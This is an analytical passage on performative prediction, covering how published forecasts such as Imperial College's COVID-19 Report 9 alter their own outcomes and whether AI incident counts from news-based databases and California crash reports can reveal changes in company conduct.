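The evidence that the Imperial College report shaped scientific advice is weaker than "well-documented" suggests. The government's scientific advisory group, SAGE, at first listed options without recommending any, and by 9 March was recommending a combination of measures without specifying which. It discussed the Imperial College work on 16 March and called for schools to close two days later. The philosopher Jonathan Birch has suggested that some members may not have realised until that discussion how far demand for intensive care would exceed supply. His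 suggestion fits the order of events, but van Basshuysen and colleagues themselves say only that the report may have shaped the advice.

News outlets gave the projections a lot of attention, but van Basshuysen and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether individuals were responding to them or to other information, such as current infections. If Report 9 changed the epidemic, it probably did so mainly through a few advisers and ministers who could change the rules for everyone.

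### Judging a forecast that averted what it predicted

The figure of 500,000 deaths in the United Kingdom was a projection of what would happen if the government did not act, rather than a forecast of what would actually happen. Deaths remained far below that number, and critics called the model too pessimistic, but the government did act, so the outcome cannot show that the projection was wrong.

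In *Why do people assume all models are forecasts?*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski compares this to a poker player who calculates that staying in the hand would probably lose a lot of money, and therefore folds. Avoiding the loss does not make the calculation wrong. Kucharski contributed to about 40 reports for a British government advisory group during the pandemic and says that hardly any of them contained a forecast.

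Projections can still be criticised despite this defence. Report 9 included scenarios with different combinations of policies, and researchers can compare the scenario closest to what the government did with what happened next. But none of the scenarios allowed for people changing their behaviour without being ordered to. The projection of 500,000 deaths assumed that the government would do nothing and that people would carry on as normal while hundreds of thousands died. According to White, one of van Basshuysen's co-authors, Ferguson later admitted that this outcome was "never really going to happen".

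The same omission appears to have affected other models. Friedman and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models*, found that Imperial College's international model and many others substantially overestimated transmission, even in the first four weeks of a forecast. They think this is likely because people and governments react when conditions get worse.

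Including the response in a forecast can create a different problem. If a forecaster assumes people will always act in time, the forecast never shows a disaster, and anyone who believes it has no reason to act. Kucharski therefore argues that modellers should not try to predict the decision their model is meant to inform. But the decision-maker still needs to know what everyone else will do. A government considering a lockdown needs projections with and without one, and both should include the precautions people would take anyway.

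van Basshuysen and colleagues propose judging models partly by their effects. They compare a model to a doctor who warns a patient that smoking and drinking will probably kill him within ten years. If the patient changes his habits and lives, nobody thinks less of the doctor. They add that modellers should consider such effects only when judging a model afterwards, and never build a model to produce the effects they want.

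The difficulty with this proposal is that a successful warning and a false alarm can leave the same record of a predicted disaster that did not occur. Telling them apart requires testing the parts of the model that the response could not have changed much. If the doctor was right about the patient's blood pressure and about how often such patients have heart attacks, the warning was probably sound. Modellers can likewise check their estimates of how deadly a virus was, or how fast it spread before people reacted. Kucharski notes that later data could test many such estimates from the British reports, including those of severity and of how easily new variants spread.

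### Whether including behaviour improves forecasts

*Systematic biases in disease forecasting* (Eksin, Paarporn and Weitz) compares simulated epidemics with and without a behavioural response. Both kinds grew at nearly the same speed at first, but those with a response ended with far fewer cases. Early growth is therefore a poor guide to the final total unless the forecaster knows how people will react. When people in the simulation did react, a model that ignored behaviour kept making poor forecasts even after repeated updates with new data.

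Many pandemic models ignored how people changed their behaviour in response to the disease. *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model* (Hong, Das and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 276 studies of COVID-19 measures, only 38% of which tried to include behaviour. *Enhancing long-term forecasting* (Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan, 2022) found that, among forecasts collected by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, those that projected people's reactions tended to be more accurate over long periods. The models behind them may also have been better in other ways, so this correlation is only weak evidence that including behaviour improved the forecasts.

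*The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior* (Pant, Lalovic and colleagues, 2026) compares four models that differ only in how they represent behaviour. Each was fitted to deaths in 19 US states and Washington, DC, from March to July 2020. One model had constant transmission, and in the other three transmission fell as deaths rose. Each of those three fitted better than the constant model in at least 18 of the 20 places.

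Compared with one of the behavioural models, the constant model also underestimated how contagious the virus was, with an R₀ typically 1.26 lower, yet overestimated the share of the population that would eventually catch it by about three percentage points. Transmission started high and then fell, so a single constant rate has to lie somewhere in between, which makes it too low for the early weeks. The model assumes that behaviour never changes, so only immunity can end the wave, and that requires more people to be infected.

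These results are good evidence that transmission fell as deaths rose, but they do not show why it fell. States issued stay-at-home orders in the same months, and the behavioural models include the effect of those orders in the response to deaths. Weitz and colleagues had warned of the opposite mistake, in which models without behaviour attribute the whole decline to official measures. Neither kind of model can isolate the effect of publishing the count.

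A model can also fit past data closely and still forecast poorly. Hong and colleagues fitted models to 120 days of data, estimated from hospital admissions in 2020, and compared their predictions with the following 60 and 90 days. Adding behaviour reduced the typical error at 60 and 90 days by 34% and 50% in Texas, 56% and 42% in Arizona, and 47% and 31% in California. In Colorado, it reduced the error by 5% at 60 days and increased it by 6% at 90. The model without behaviour already predicted a winter wave there because of the seasons, so there was less for behaviour to explain.

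Some modellers use data on people's movements instead of predicting how people will respond. *Comparative evaluation of behavioral epidemic models using COVID-19 data* (Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani, 2025) compared three behavioural models in nine parts of the world. According to a summary in Queen Mary University of London's *Epidemic modelling and the challenge of accounting for human behaviour*, models that calculated the response from the epidemic itself often matched or outperformed models driven by data, both in fitting the first wave and in forecasting it.

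Forecasting is hardest early in an epidemic, when forecasts could do the most good. Osi and Ghaffarzadegan (2024), in *Parameter estimation in behavioral epidemic models with endogenous societal risk-response*, simulated 100 epidemics in which people reacted to deaths. They gave different models the first 60, 120 or 365 days of data and used each to predict deaths over the following year. The table compares the errors with those of the behavioural model given 60 days of data.

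| Data available | Model without behaviour | Model with behaviour | Model with behaviour, plus data on contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 11% lower | (baseline) | 8% lower |
| 120 days | 93% higher | 36% lower | 79% lower |
| 365 days | 36% lower | 82% lower | 82% lower |

After 60 days, the model without behaviour was slightly better, even though the other model had exactly the right structure. People had barely begun to react, so the data on deaths contained almost no information about how strongly people would react. By 120 days the first wave had passed, and the model without behaviour was much worse. Osi and Ghaffarzadegan warn that its early success could lead forecasters to trust it for too long. Data on people's contacts helped most at 120 days, and even small samples from the first wave improved the estimates considerably.

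## How strong must the feedback be before it matters?

Any feedback changes the later outcome, but how strong it must be to matter depends on how the statistic is used. A forecaster wants an accurate forecast. A regulator who compares this year's AI incidents with last year's wants to know how much of the difference came from publishing the figures. Feedback can stop causing forecast errors and still account for a large part of the difference the regulator sees, so no single cut-off works for both.

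### A number that comes true

Grunberg and Modigliani's theorem guarantees that a correct public prediction exists if the response function is continuous and bounded, however strongly people respond. For a prediction that is a single number, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner reproduce a proof that takes one drawing. The drawing is a square with the published number along the bottom and the outcome up the side, both running from the lowest possible value to the highest. On the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, the outcome equals the published number. The response function is a curve that crosses the square from left to right. At the left edge the diagonal is at the bottom of the square, so the curve must start on or above it. At the right edge the diagonal is at the top, so the curve must end on or below it. Because the curve is continuous, it must touch the diagonal somewhere,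 and the published number at that point comes true.

If the response to a published forecast changes abruptly at some threshold, there may be no forecast that stays accurate once published. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a stylised COVID-19 example. The government orders social distancing only if the forecast probability of many infections is above one half. There are few infections with distancing and many without it, so every possible forecast is wrong.

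Their remedy is to forecast infections separately for each decision the government could make, with few expected under distancing and many without it. This pair of forecasts is correct whatever the government decides, as long as the forecasts affect infections only through that decision. If residents also read them and choose to stay at home, the forecasts have to account for that too, which Report 9's scenarios did not.

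### Publishing each outcome as the next forecast

A correct number may exist without the publisher ever reaching it. Suppose an agency publishes a forecast p of next year's incidents, and the outcome is

y = 100 + s·p

where s is the feedback strength. As in the earlier town example, publishing nothing has the same effect as publishing zero, so without a forecast there would be 100 incidents.

Suppose s is −0.2. An agency that ignores the feedback forecasts 100 incidents, companies take more care, and there are 80, which is 20 fewer than forecast. If the agency then publishes each year's outcome as its forecast for the next, the following outcomes are 84, 83.2 and 83.36, and they settle at 83.3.

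Forecast and outcome agree at a level of 100/(1 − s). Each round multiplies the distance from that level by s. With s = −0.2, the distance shrinks to a fifth and changes sign each round. With s = 0.5, an agency that starts at 100 sees 150, 175 and 187.5 incidents, climbing towards 200.

With s = −1.2, forecast and outcome agree at 45.5, so an agency that published that number would be right every year. But if it first publishes 50 and then uses each outcome as its next forecast, the outcomes are 40, 52, 37.6, 54.9 and 34.1, and each swing is a fifth larger than the one before. The number of incidents cannot fall below zero, so the series eventually hits zero and then alternates between 100 and 0. When an agency republishes the latest outcome, the series settles only if s is between −1 and 1.

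### Predictions made by a model

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), who introduced performative prediction, study a model that makes many separate predictions, such as a bank's model of each loan applicant's risk of default. The bank charges more interest to applicants it rates as riskier, which makes them more likely to default. The bank then retrains its model on the new data, and the new model changes the data again.

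θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. The distribution map, D(θ), gives the distribution of data that results when the bank uses the model with parameters θ. It has the same role as the response function, but describes a whole population instead of a single outcome.

The sensitivity, ε, limits how much the data can change when the model changes:

distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) ≤ ε × distance between θ and θ′.

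The distance between two distributions is the "earth mover's distance", the smallest average distance the data points must move to turn one distribution into the other. If raising a forecast by one unit lowers every outcome by 0.2, the sensitivity ε is 0.2. Sensitivity therefore measures the size of the feedback but not its direction.

A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data it produces, so a bank that retrains it on that data gets the same model back. A model is performatively optimal if no other model, once in use, would have a smaller error on the data it produced.

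The stable and optimal predictions can differ. Suppose an event would have a 60% probability if it did not respond to predictions, but each percentage point by which the prediction exceeds 50% adds 0.2 points. The stable prediction is 62.5%, because publishing it makes the probability 62.5%. The optimal prediction, which has the smallest average squared error, is 66.7%. It is too high, since it raises the probability to only 63.3%, but its error is slightly smaller than the stable prediction's (0.2333 against 0.2344) because an event is easier to predict when its probability is further from 50%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing error by making the event more predictable "steering", as opposed to learning.

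Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that stability is much easier to check than optimality. The bank can check stability by retraining on its current data and seeing whether the model changes. To check optimality, it would need to know how people would have responded to every other model. In the linear example, the stable and optimal forecasts are the same because publication moves the outcome without making it more or less predictable.

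### When retraining settles

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Both γ and β describe the loss, the measure of error that the bank minimises when it trains the model. The number γ is the loss's minimum curvature, the slowest rate at which its slope changes as the model's parameters change. If γ is large, the error rises steeply on either side of the best model, so a change in the data moves the best model less. The number β limits how much the slope can change when a data point moves by one unit, so a small change in the data can move the best model a long way if β is large.

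The proof compares two models before and after one round of retraining. If their parameters start a distance d apart, the data they produce are at most εd apart, so the slopes of the two losses differ by at most βεd. Because the losses have a curvature of at least γ, this difference moves the best model by at most βεd/γ. Retraining therefore multiplies the distance between the models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, repeated retraining brings every starting model to the same point, and after k rounds a model's distance from that point is at most (εβ/γ)^k times its original distance.

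If the loss for a single published forecast of an average is half the squared error, ½(y − p)², its slope with respect to p is p − y. Changing either p or y by one changes the slope by one, so γ = 1 and β = 1. Retraining then converges if ε is below 1, which is the same as the condition in the linear example that s lies between −1 and 1.

Above the threshold, retraining may or may not converge, because sensitivity measures the steepest response anywhere and a series may settle without reaching that steep part. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues also show that if the loss has no minimum curvature, retraining can oscillate forever even when the feedback is very weak.

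### Settling down with a large effect

The feedback can still matter when the published figures converge. Every value of s in this table satisfies the condition for convergence, and in each case the agency starts by publishing 100.

| Feedback strength | First outcome | Level at which the series settles | Compared with publishing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 95 | 95.2 | 5% lower |
| −0.2 | 80 | 83.3 | 17% lower |
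| −0.8 | 20 | 55.6 | 44% lower |
| 0.5 | 150 | 200 | 100% higher |
| 0.9 | 190 | 1,000 | 900% higher |

With s = 0.5, publication doubles the number of incidents. Once the series has settled, the agency correctly forecasts 200 incidents every year. An analyst who looked only at those years would find no forecast errors and no trend, and might conclude that publication had no effect. Similarly, deaths hold steady during the epidemic plateau in the previous section because people are responding to them.

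A series can also take so long to settle that it resembles an ordinary trend. With s = 0.9, the tenth outcome is about 686, still well short of the 1,000 at which the series settles. The annual figures would show a decade of steady growth, and a reader couldn't tell from them that publication had caused it.

Strong feedback may also be what the publisher wants. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, gives the example of a hospital that predicts which patients will soon have to return. Staff follow up with the high-risk patients, and some of those patients stay well. The more returns this prevents, the more often the prediction is wrong. Fybish and Susnjak therefore propose rating the strength of the feedback separately from the severity of its consequences.

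In real data, not everything responds to the prediction. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, divide the data into a share that responds and a share, α, that does not. If α is constant, retraining can keep up with the stable model as long as

ε < γ/((1 − α)β).

In the linear example, suppose s is −1.2 among the companies that respond to the forecast, but companies responsible for 60% of incidents ignore it. The overall feedback strength is then −0.48, and the series settles at about 68 instead of swinging more and more widely.

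The part of the count that does not respond to publication may change for other reasons, which brings back forecast errors. Suppose s is −0.2 but growing use of AI adds ten incidents a year to the original 100. An agency that republishes the latest outcome will eventually be about eight too low every year, compared with ten too low without any feedback. Most of the error comes from growth, so the size of a forecast error is a poor measure of feedback. Lee and Zrnic prove more generally that the total extra error from retraining depends on how far the stable model moves over time.

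### Accurate predictions that do harm

Perdomo's 2025 result is that a forecaster can always learn to make accurate predictions, where "accurate" means calibrated. For example, across all the occasions when a calibrated forecaster gives a probability of 30%, the event happens about 30% of the time. One method is to record past errors and choose each new prediction so that the overestimates and underestimates in similar cases balance.

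If the response changes abruptly as the prediction changes, the forecaster may have to choose between predictions at random to be right on average. Perdomo gives an example in which the true probability is one percentage point above the prediction when the prediction is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise, so no single prediction is exactly right. But if the forecaster chooses at random between 50% and a very slightly higher number, the errors cancel on average.

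These predictions are almost useless, because the forecaster always gives about 50% and the event happens about half the time. The average squared error is 0.25, the highest any prediction in the example can produce. If the forecaster had predicted 0%, the event would have happened 1% of the time, and the average squared error would have been 0.01. The calibrated forecaster would not see from the data that this error was lower, because nobody observes what would have followed a different prediction.

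Accurate predictions can also hide harm to the people they are about. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, the hospital decides to treat only the patients a model predicts will live longest, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who benefit most.

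In an invented example, 70% of patients with slow-growing tumours survive for six months. Among those with fast-growing tumours, 50% survive with radiotherapy and 30% without it. Before the hospital uses the model, the gap between the groups is 20 percentage points. Afterwards, patients with fast-growing tumours no longer get radiotherapy and the gap is 40 points, so the model now separates survivors from non-survivors better. A hospital that monitored only this ability, known as discrimination, would think the model was working well.

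A calibration check would reveal a change, because the model still predicts 50% survival for a group in which only 30% now survive. But if the hospital then retrains the model, the prediction falls to 30%, doctors continue to withhold treatment, and the prediction keeps coming true. The model is now calibrated and stable, but patients who would have lived with treatment still die.

van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it has not improved any treatment decision. Either the treatment stayed the same or it changed only for patients on whom it had no effect. Their proof covers a simple case, in which doctors previously treated everyone or no one and the model divides patients into two groups. In that case, a model that becomes less accurate may be doing good.

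Both of those examples involve predictions about separate cases. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (Góis et al., 2024) studies forecasts of what a group will do, which is closer to a published count. The group's members face a collective risk, and each decides whether to trust the forecast based on how accurate earlier ones were. Searching for stable and accurate forecasts was likely to lead to the worst outcome for the group. This could happen if, for example, everyone believes a forecast that too few people will contribute to a flood barrier. Nobody then has much reason to contribute, so the forecast comes true.

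### Stability without weak feedback

The theorem of Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues applies only when the feedback is weaker than a certain threshold. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that around and above this threshold, finding a single stable model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem for which computer scientists doubt that any fast method exists.

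This difficulty arises for models with many parameters. An agency that publishes a single number could find the correct forecast by trial and error if the response is continuous. If the outcome is higher than the forecast, a correct forecast lies somewhere above it, and if the outcome is lower, one lies somewhere below, so the agency can halve the range it has to search each time it publishes. This works even when s is −1.2, but only if people respond in the same way every time.

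Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid the difficulty by choosing at random from a collection of models. They make no assumption about how people respond, so their method allows for strong or abrupt responses. Abrupt responses are common. For example, schools often give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cut-off, so a tiny change in the prediction can determine whether a pupil gets help.

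Their proof relies on "no-regret" algorithms, which update a model after every round. Over time, their average error is almost as low as that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. This holds even if an opponent sees each model before choosing the data, so it also holds when the data come from people reacting to the model. Choosing at random from all the models used so far is therefore almost stable, because no single model would have done much better on the data those models produced.

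One such algorithm retrains on all past data instead of only the latest. In the linear example, this means publishing the average of all past outcomes. With s = −1.2 and a first forecast of 50, the next forecasts are 40, 46, 45.6 and 45.5. Republishing only the latest outcome had made the forecasts swing ever more widely. Much of the instability therefore came from discarding older data, rather than from the feedback alone.

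Forecasts can be stable in this sense and still be wrong every time. Farina and Perdomo repeat an example from the 2020 paper in which the outcome is 0 if the forecast is above one half and 1 otherwise. If an agency republishes the latest outcome, its forecast alternates between 0 and 1 and is wrong by 1 every time. If it publishes the average of past outcomes, its forecast ends up close to one half, which is right on average but wrong by about one half every time.

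### How much a publisher can change

Performative power, described by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, measures how much change a publisher could cause in total, which feedback strength does not show. It is the largest average change in people's data that a firm could cause through any action open to it.

They illustrate it with a calculation about Google Search and a rival shopping-comparison site. In online experiments, moving a search result down from the top position reduced its traffic by up to 66%. They assume the effect is a fifth smaller for a result in second place, and use that lower figure, 53%, for both positions. If 80% of the site's traffic comes from Google, and 70% of that arrives while the site is in one of the top two positions, Google can influence about 30% of the site's traffic (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53). Google would have little power over a site that got few of its visitors from Google,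 even if the effect on each user were large.

Competition reduces this power. In one simple economic model, two firms that offer identical services have none, because users can switch. Published figures may also have less effect when readers have other sources. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) analyses prediction markets, where people bet on events and the prices serve as public forecasts. It argues that a price has more influence when no poll or expert consensus competes with it. It also notes that political donors and journalists respond to polls, debates and market prices at once, and that existing research cannot reliably separate the effect of the prices from the rest.

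An honest organisation that compiles AI incident counts can choose whether to publish them, how soon, how prominently, and whether to name the companies involved, but it can't choose the counts themselves. Its performative power depends on how much those choices would change what companies and users do. A small database could have a lot of this power if large customers consult no other source.

### One count and many readers

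The linear example applies directly to an incident count because it has one published number and one outcome. The more general theorems are harder to apply because they mostly concern models that make predictions about individuals. Sensitivity in those theorems means the response to a change in a model's parameters, which an incident count doesn't have.

An incident count is also not a forecast. Whether the series converges matters to someone who uses the latest count to predict the next one, but a regulator who wants to know whether AI systems have become safer needs to compare the outcome with publication to the outcome without it. The difference can be large even when the series is perfectly stable.

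The basic framework also assumes that people respond to the same model in the same way every time. But readers of public statistics remember earlier figures and may grow used to them, as some people seem to have done during the pandemic. Farina and Perdomo extend their result to populations that respond to the whole history of models, but the extension does not help measure how strongly people responded to a particular count.

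The shortage of data is a more serious obstacle. A bank can give thousands of applicants different scores and observe what each one does. An incident database gives all its readers the same total, so its publishers can observe only one overall result. In Perdomo's 2025 theorem, the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations, so cutting it to roughly a tenth takes at least a hundred observations. With one published total a year, that would take at least a century, and the AI systems, their users and the laws would all have changed in that time.

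## Are AI incident counts good enough to show a change in conduct?

For most kinds of harm, AI incident counts are not good enough to show a change in conduct. The best-known counts come from news articles, so they depend on what journalists cover and on how many articles editors and software process. Such a count could miss a change in a company's conduct, or rise or fall when no company had changed its behaviour. Compulsory crash reports for automated vehicles are a better record, and researchers have used them to check one of the news-based counts.

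### Two counts made from the news

The AI Incident Database, a public archive that opened in 2020, accepts any alleged harm or near-harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. Anyone can submit an article, and editors review it. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied the 962 incidents in the archive in March 2025. Most submitters sent in a single report, but a handful sent in hundreds, and the most prolific were current or former editors. The total therefore depends heavily on how much time a few people spend on the archive. Companies contribute little. Only 5.8% of the incidents added since editors began recording official responses have had one.

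The database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Until 2022 there had been fewer than 100 a year. These totals are provisional because editors keep adding incidents from earlier years, which is probably why the news site Cybernews counted only 346 for 2025, as reported by TechRound. The editors' workload may also explain part of the increase. They had cleared much of an initial backlog of reports by about November 2024, according to the database's newsletter, *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025), and this presumably left more time for new ones.

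More recent figures are grouped by when editors added the incidents, not when they happened. Atherton's roundup for August to October 2025 covers 101 new entries, and the next three quarterly roundups cover 108, 109 and 148. By September 2026 the AI Incident Database had reached incident number 1697. One of the latest entries was the arrest of a Kansas police officer, which a local television station had reported in October 2022.

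Each entry counts as one, however much harm it describes. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 108 entries for November 2025 to January 2026, including deepfake adverts that defrauded 5,000 investors in Sweden and a driverless car that ran over a cat. The count would still be 108 if the adverts had defrauded half as many people.

The other main count is the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Its software collects news in many languages and sorts the reported events into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which could have. The monthly count peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. OECD (2025), a continually updated page, showed a total of about 17,000 incidents and hazards in September 2026. According to the same page,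 incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, so a growing count may partly reflect growing coverage of AI in general. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) accordingly compares how much of the coverage each type of harm receives, which measures attention rather than how often the harm occurs.

### Reports that companies must make

Official reporting schemes could avoid the dependence on journalists, but most are narrow and few lead to public figures. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the schemes that existed in May 2026. Under the European Union's AI Act, companies that make or use high-risk AI systems must report serious incidents to national authorities, and developers of general-purpose models with systemic risks must report them to the EU's AI Office. No authority has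 to combine these reports or publish them. A report can lead to an investigation, which may change what a company does, but that would be an effect of regulation and not of a published statistic.

California's SB 53 applies only to a handful of developers of the most advanced models. They must report catastrophic harms, security breaches and losses of control, but the individual reports stay confidential. The state's Office of Emergency Services must produce anonymised summaries every year from 2027. Because the law covers so few companies and only severe events, the numbers are likely to be small, and customers will not be able to tell which developer had the incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, has a similarly narrow scope.

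Driverless cars are the main exception. Companies that test them on California's public roads must report every collision to the Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days and report each year how many miles their cars drove autonomously. They face penalties if they do not. The department publishes the reports, so researchers can divide the number of collisions by the number of miles driven autonomously.

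### The database beside California's collision reports

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, used these reports to test how well the AI Incident Database tracks driverless car collisions. One of them, Sean McGregor, started the database. They count 85 months of data, but the dates they give, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74. Each month, the database gained zero to four incidents, while companies reported up to 22 collisions.

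The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell in exact proportion and 0 would mean no straight-line relationship. Squaring the correlation shows that one series accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Because news coverage might arrive late, Abraham and colleagues also shifted the series against each other by up to six months. The strongest correlation was 0.199, with the database two months behind, and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

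Some of this weakness comes from small numbers. If collisions averaged ten a month with a standard deviation of five, monthly counts from even a random 6% sample would have a correlation of only about 0.37 with the monthly totals. But the database is not a sample of California collisions. Of the three incidents with the highest severity rating in its driverless car series, one involved the navigation app Waze during a wildfire and another was an allegation that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software.

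Abraham and colleagues then assigned each month to one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", according to how high the count was and whether it was rising. The two series were in the same phase in 15.3% of months, and chance alone would have produced 9.7%. A statistic called Cohen's kappa expresses the improvement over chance as a fraction of the largest possible improvement:

(15.3 − 9.7) / (100 − 9.7) = 0.062.

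A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Here kappa could not have exceeded about 0.4, because the database had no incidents in 54% of months, while companies reported at least one collision every month. Even in months when the database had incidents, the phases matched only about a third of the time.

The database's count also shows a different trend from the rate per mile. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the period with mileage data, the monthly number of incidents barely changed, but the number per million miles fell by 0.023 a month, or about 1.1 over the four years. The average rate was 1.67, so if the fall was real, driverless cars became much safer while the published count stayed almost flat.

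The evidence for that improvement is weak. The fall has a p-value of 0.274, so if there were no real trend, chance would produce a slope at least this steep about 27% of the time. The rate is also rough, because it divides incidents from several places by miles driven only in California. Abraham and colleagues conclude that growth in driving, rather than worsening safety, accounts for the number of incidents. Their data are consistent with this but do not establish it.

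A clearer example of the count failing to reflect a change in conduct comes from October 2023, when the robotaxi company Cruise suspended its operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise had been reporting six to eight collisions a month, and that number fell to nearly zero. In the AI Incident Database, driverless car incidents were slightly more frequent in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. Abraham and colleagues attribute this to a surge in press coverage. The increase was not statistically significant, so it is only weak evidence that the count rose, but the count did not fall even though a large operator had taken its cars off the road.

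An algorithm that looks for lasting shifts in a series also found a break in Cruise's official collision reports within three months of the suspension, but it found none in the database around that time.

### When publicity adds to the count

A count made from news articles is open to reporting effects, because readers may submit their own cases and journalists who read about a trend may look for more examples of it.

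In February 2026 the database could have had such an effect. Atherton's roundup of the 108 new entries, published on 2 February, included the heading "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model". Four days later the *Guardian* ran the headline "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds". The "study" was the roundup, an informal blog post. It listed many examples of fraud but gave neither a total nor a comparison with the previous quarter, and some of the incidents were old. Abraham and colleagues, who recount the episode, see it as a sign of how much the public wants statements of this kind.

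If the article prompted a wave of reports, the effect on the count was too small to see. Atherton's next roundup (2026), for February to April, has 109 new entries, one more than the previous roundup. Synthetic-media scams were the largest category, with 22, but several of these were adverts from 2023 and 2024 that Atherton had found by searching Balkan news sites for incidents the database had missed. Editors can also process only so many articles, so some submissions might have been left in a queue, uncounted.

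The increase to 148 entries in the following quarter shows how attention can raise the count. According to Atherton's roundup for May to July (2026), reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election led the editors to look more closely at the local press and then to search earlier months. At least 15 of the 148 entries came from Kosovo. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurred, because they partly reflect what the editors chose to research. News stories, rather than the publication of a total, set off this reporting effect.

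The OECD's monitor can count a published statistic as an incident. In January 2026 it added an entry titled *AI-Driven Impersonation Scams Cause Record Crypto Losses in 2025* (OECD, 2026). The entry was based on news of figures from Chainalysis, a company that analyses cryptocurrency transactions, including a 1,400% increase in impersonation scams. The monitor's software classified this as an incident because the article described real harm. Publishing the figures therefore directly raised the monitor's count by one, a tiny effect in a month with 435 incidents.

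Changes in disclosure can distort the figures more when analysts estimate how much harm each entry represents. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, among users in the United States. They found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Six of the 12 were about individual people, three were about safety tests, and three were composites, one of which drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users. The estimated number of harmful conversations rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, nearly all of them from the six entries that were not about individuals. Much of the apparent increase may therefore reflect what companies and testers disclosed in 2025 rather than a change in how chatbots behaved.

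### The checks that epidemiologists had

Epidemic case counts have the same weakness as AI incident counts. If a health office doubles its testing, the published count can double even if the epidemic has not grown.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, epidemiologists could compare cases with hospital admissions and deaths, which depended much less on how many people chose to take a test. If cases doubled while the number of people in hospital stayed the same, the extra cases probably came from extra testing. Some countries also ran surveys, as in Britain, where the Office for National Statistics tested people from randomly chosen households, whether or not they felt ill, so its estimates of infections didn't depend on who came forward. Each source had faults, such as the late registration of deaths in Mexico, but the faults differed, so epidemiologists could use one source to find errors in another.

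AI incidents have few such checks outside driving. One is a survey of business leaders by the AI Index and the consulting firm McKinsey. The share of organisations that reported an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, while the AI Incident Database's total rose by 55%. The number of incidents may have grown even though that share did not, because among the organisations that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. The database's rise could therefore be more than an improvement in finding incidents. The survey also left out China, and it covers incidents inside organisations, whereas many of the database's entries concern scams against the public.

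### Correcting for delay, exposure and attention

When there are no independent checks, analysts can try to adjust the count. Abraham and colleagues did this for 296 deepfake incidents in the database, adjusting for late reports, for the growing use of deepfake tools and for media attention.

To correct for delay, they measured how long earlier reports had taken to appear. Since 2021 the median delay had been one day, and 97.7% of incidents had a report within four months. They scaled up the counts for the most recent months to allow for reports still to come, multiplying the latest by as much as five.

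This correction works only if the delays stay the same, and publicity can shorten them. Suppose 20 of a month's 100 incidents normally enter the record by the end of the month, so analysts multiply by five. If a newspaper article prompts people to report sooner and 40 of the 100 enter by then, the corrected figure will be 200. The correction also cannot account for an editor's decision to search for old cases, as Atherton did in Kosovo.

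Correcting for exposure requires a measure of use, but nobody knows how many people make deepfakes. Abraham and colleagues instead used the number of stars, a kind of bookmark, that eight deepfake projects had received on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They assumed that each star lost half its value every two years. From February to September 2025 the database averaged 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the highest level in the series. After the adjustments, however, the risk was close to its long-run average because the number of stars had also grown. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the risk had fallen or the number of stars had just grown faster than the number of incidents.

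The number of Google searches for "deepfake" served as the measure of media attention. When searches were one standard deviation higher, there were 88% more incidents, which might be evidence of a strong reporting effect. But the estimate is very imprecise, with a margin of error from about 15% fewer incidents to four times as many. People also search more when there is more harm to read about, so adjusting for searches may remove a real increase.

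Adjusting for attention is even riskier when the question is whether publication changes conduct. A company that fixes its product because of bad headlines does so when attention is high. An analyst who treats every change that accompanies attention as a distortion will therefore remove some of the effect on conduct from the corrected figures.

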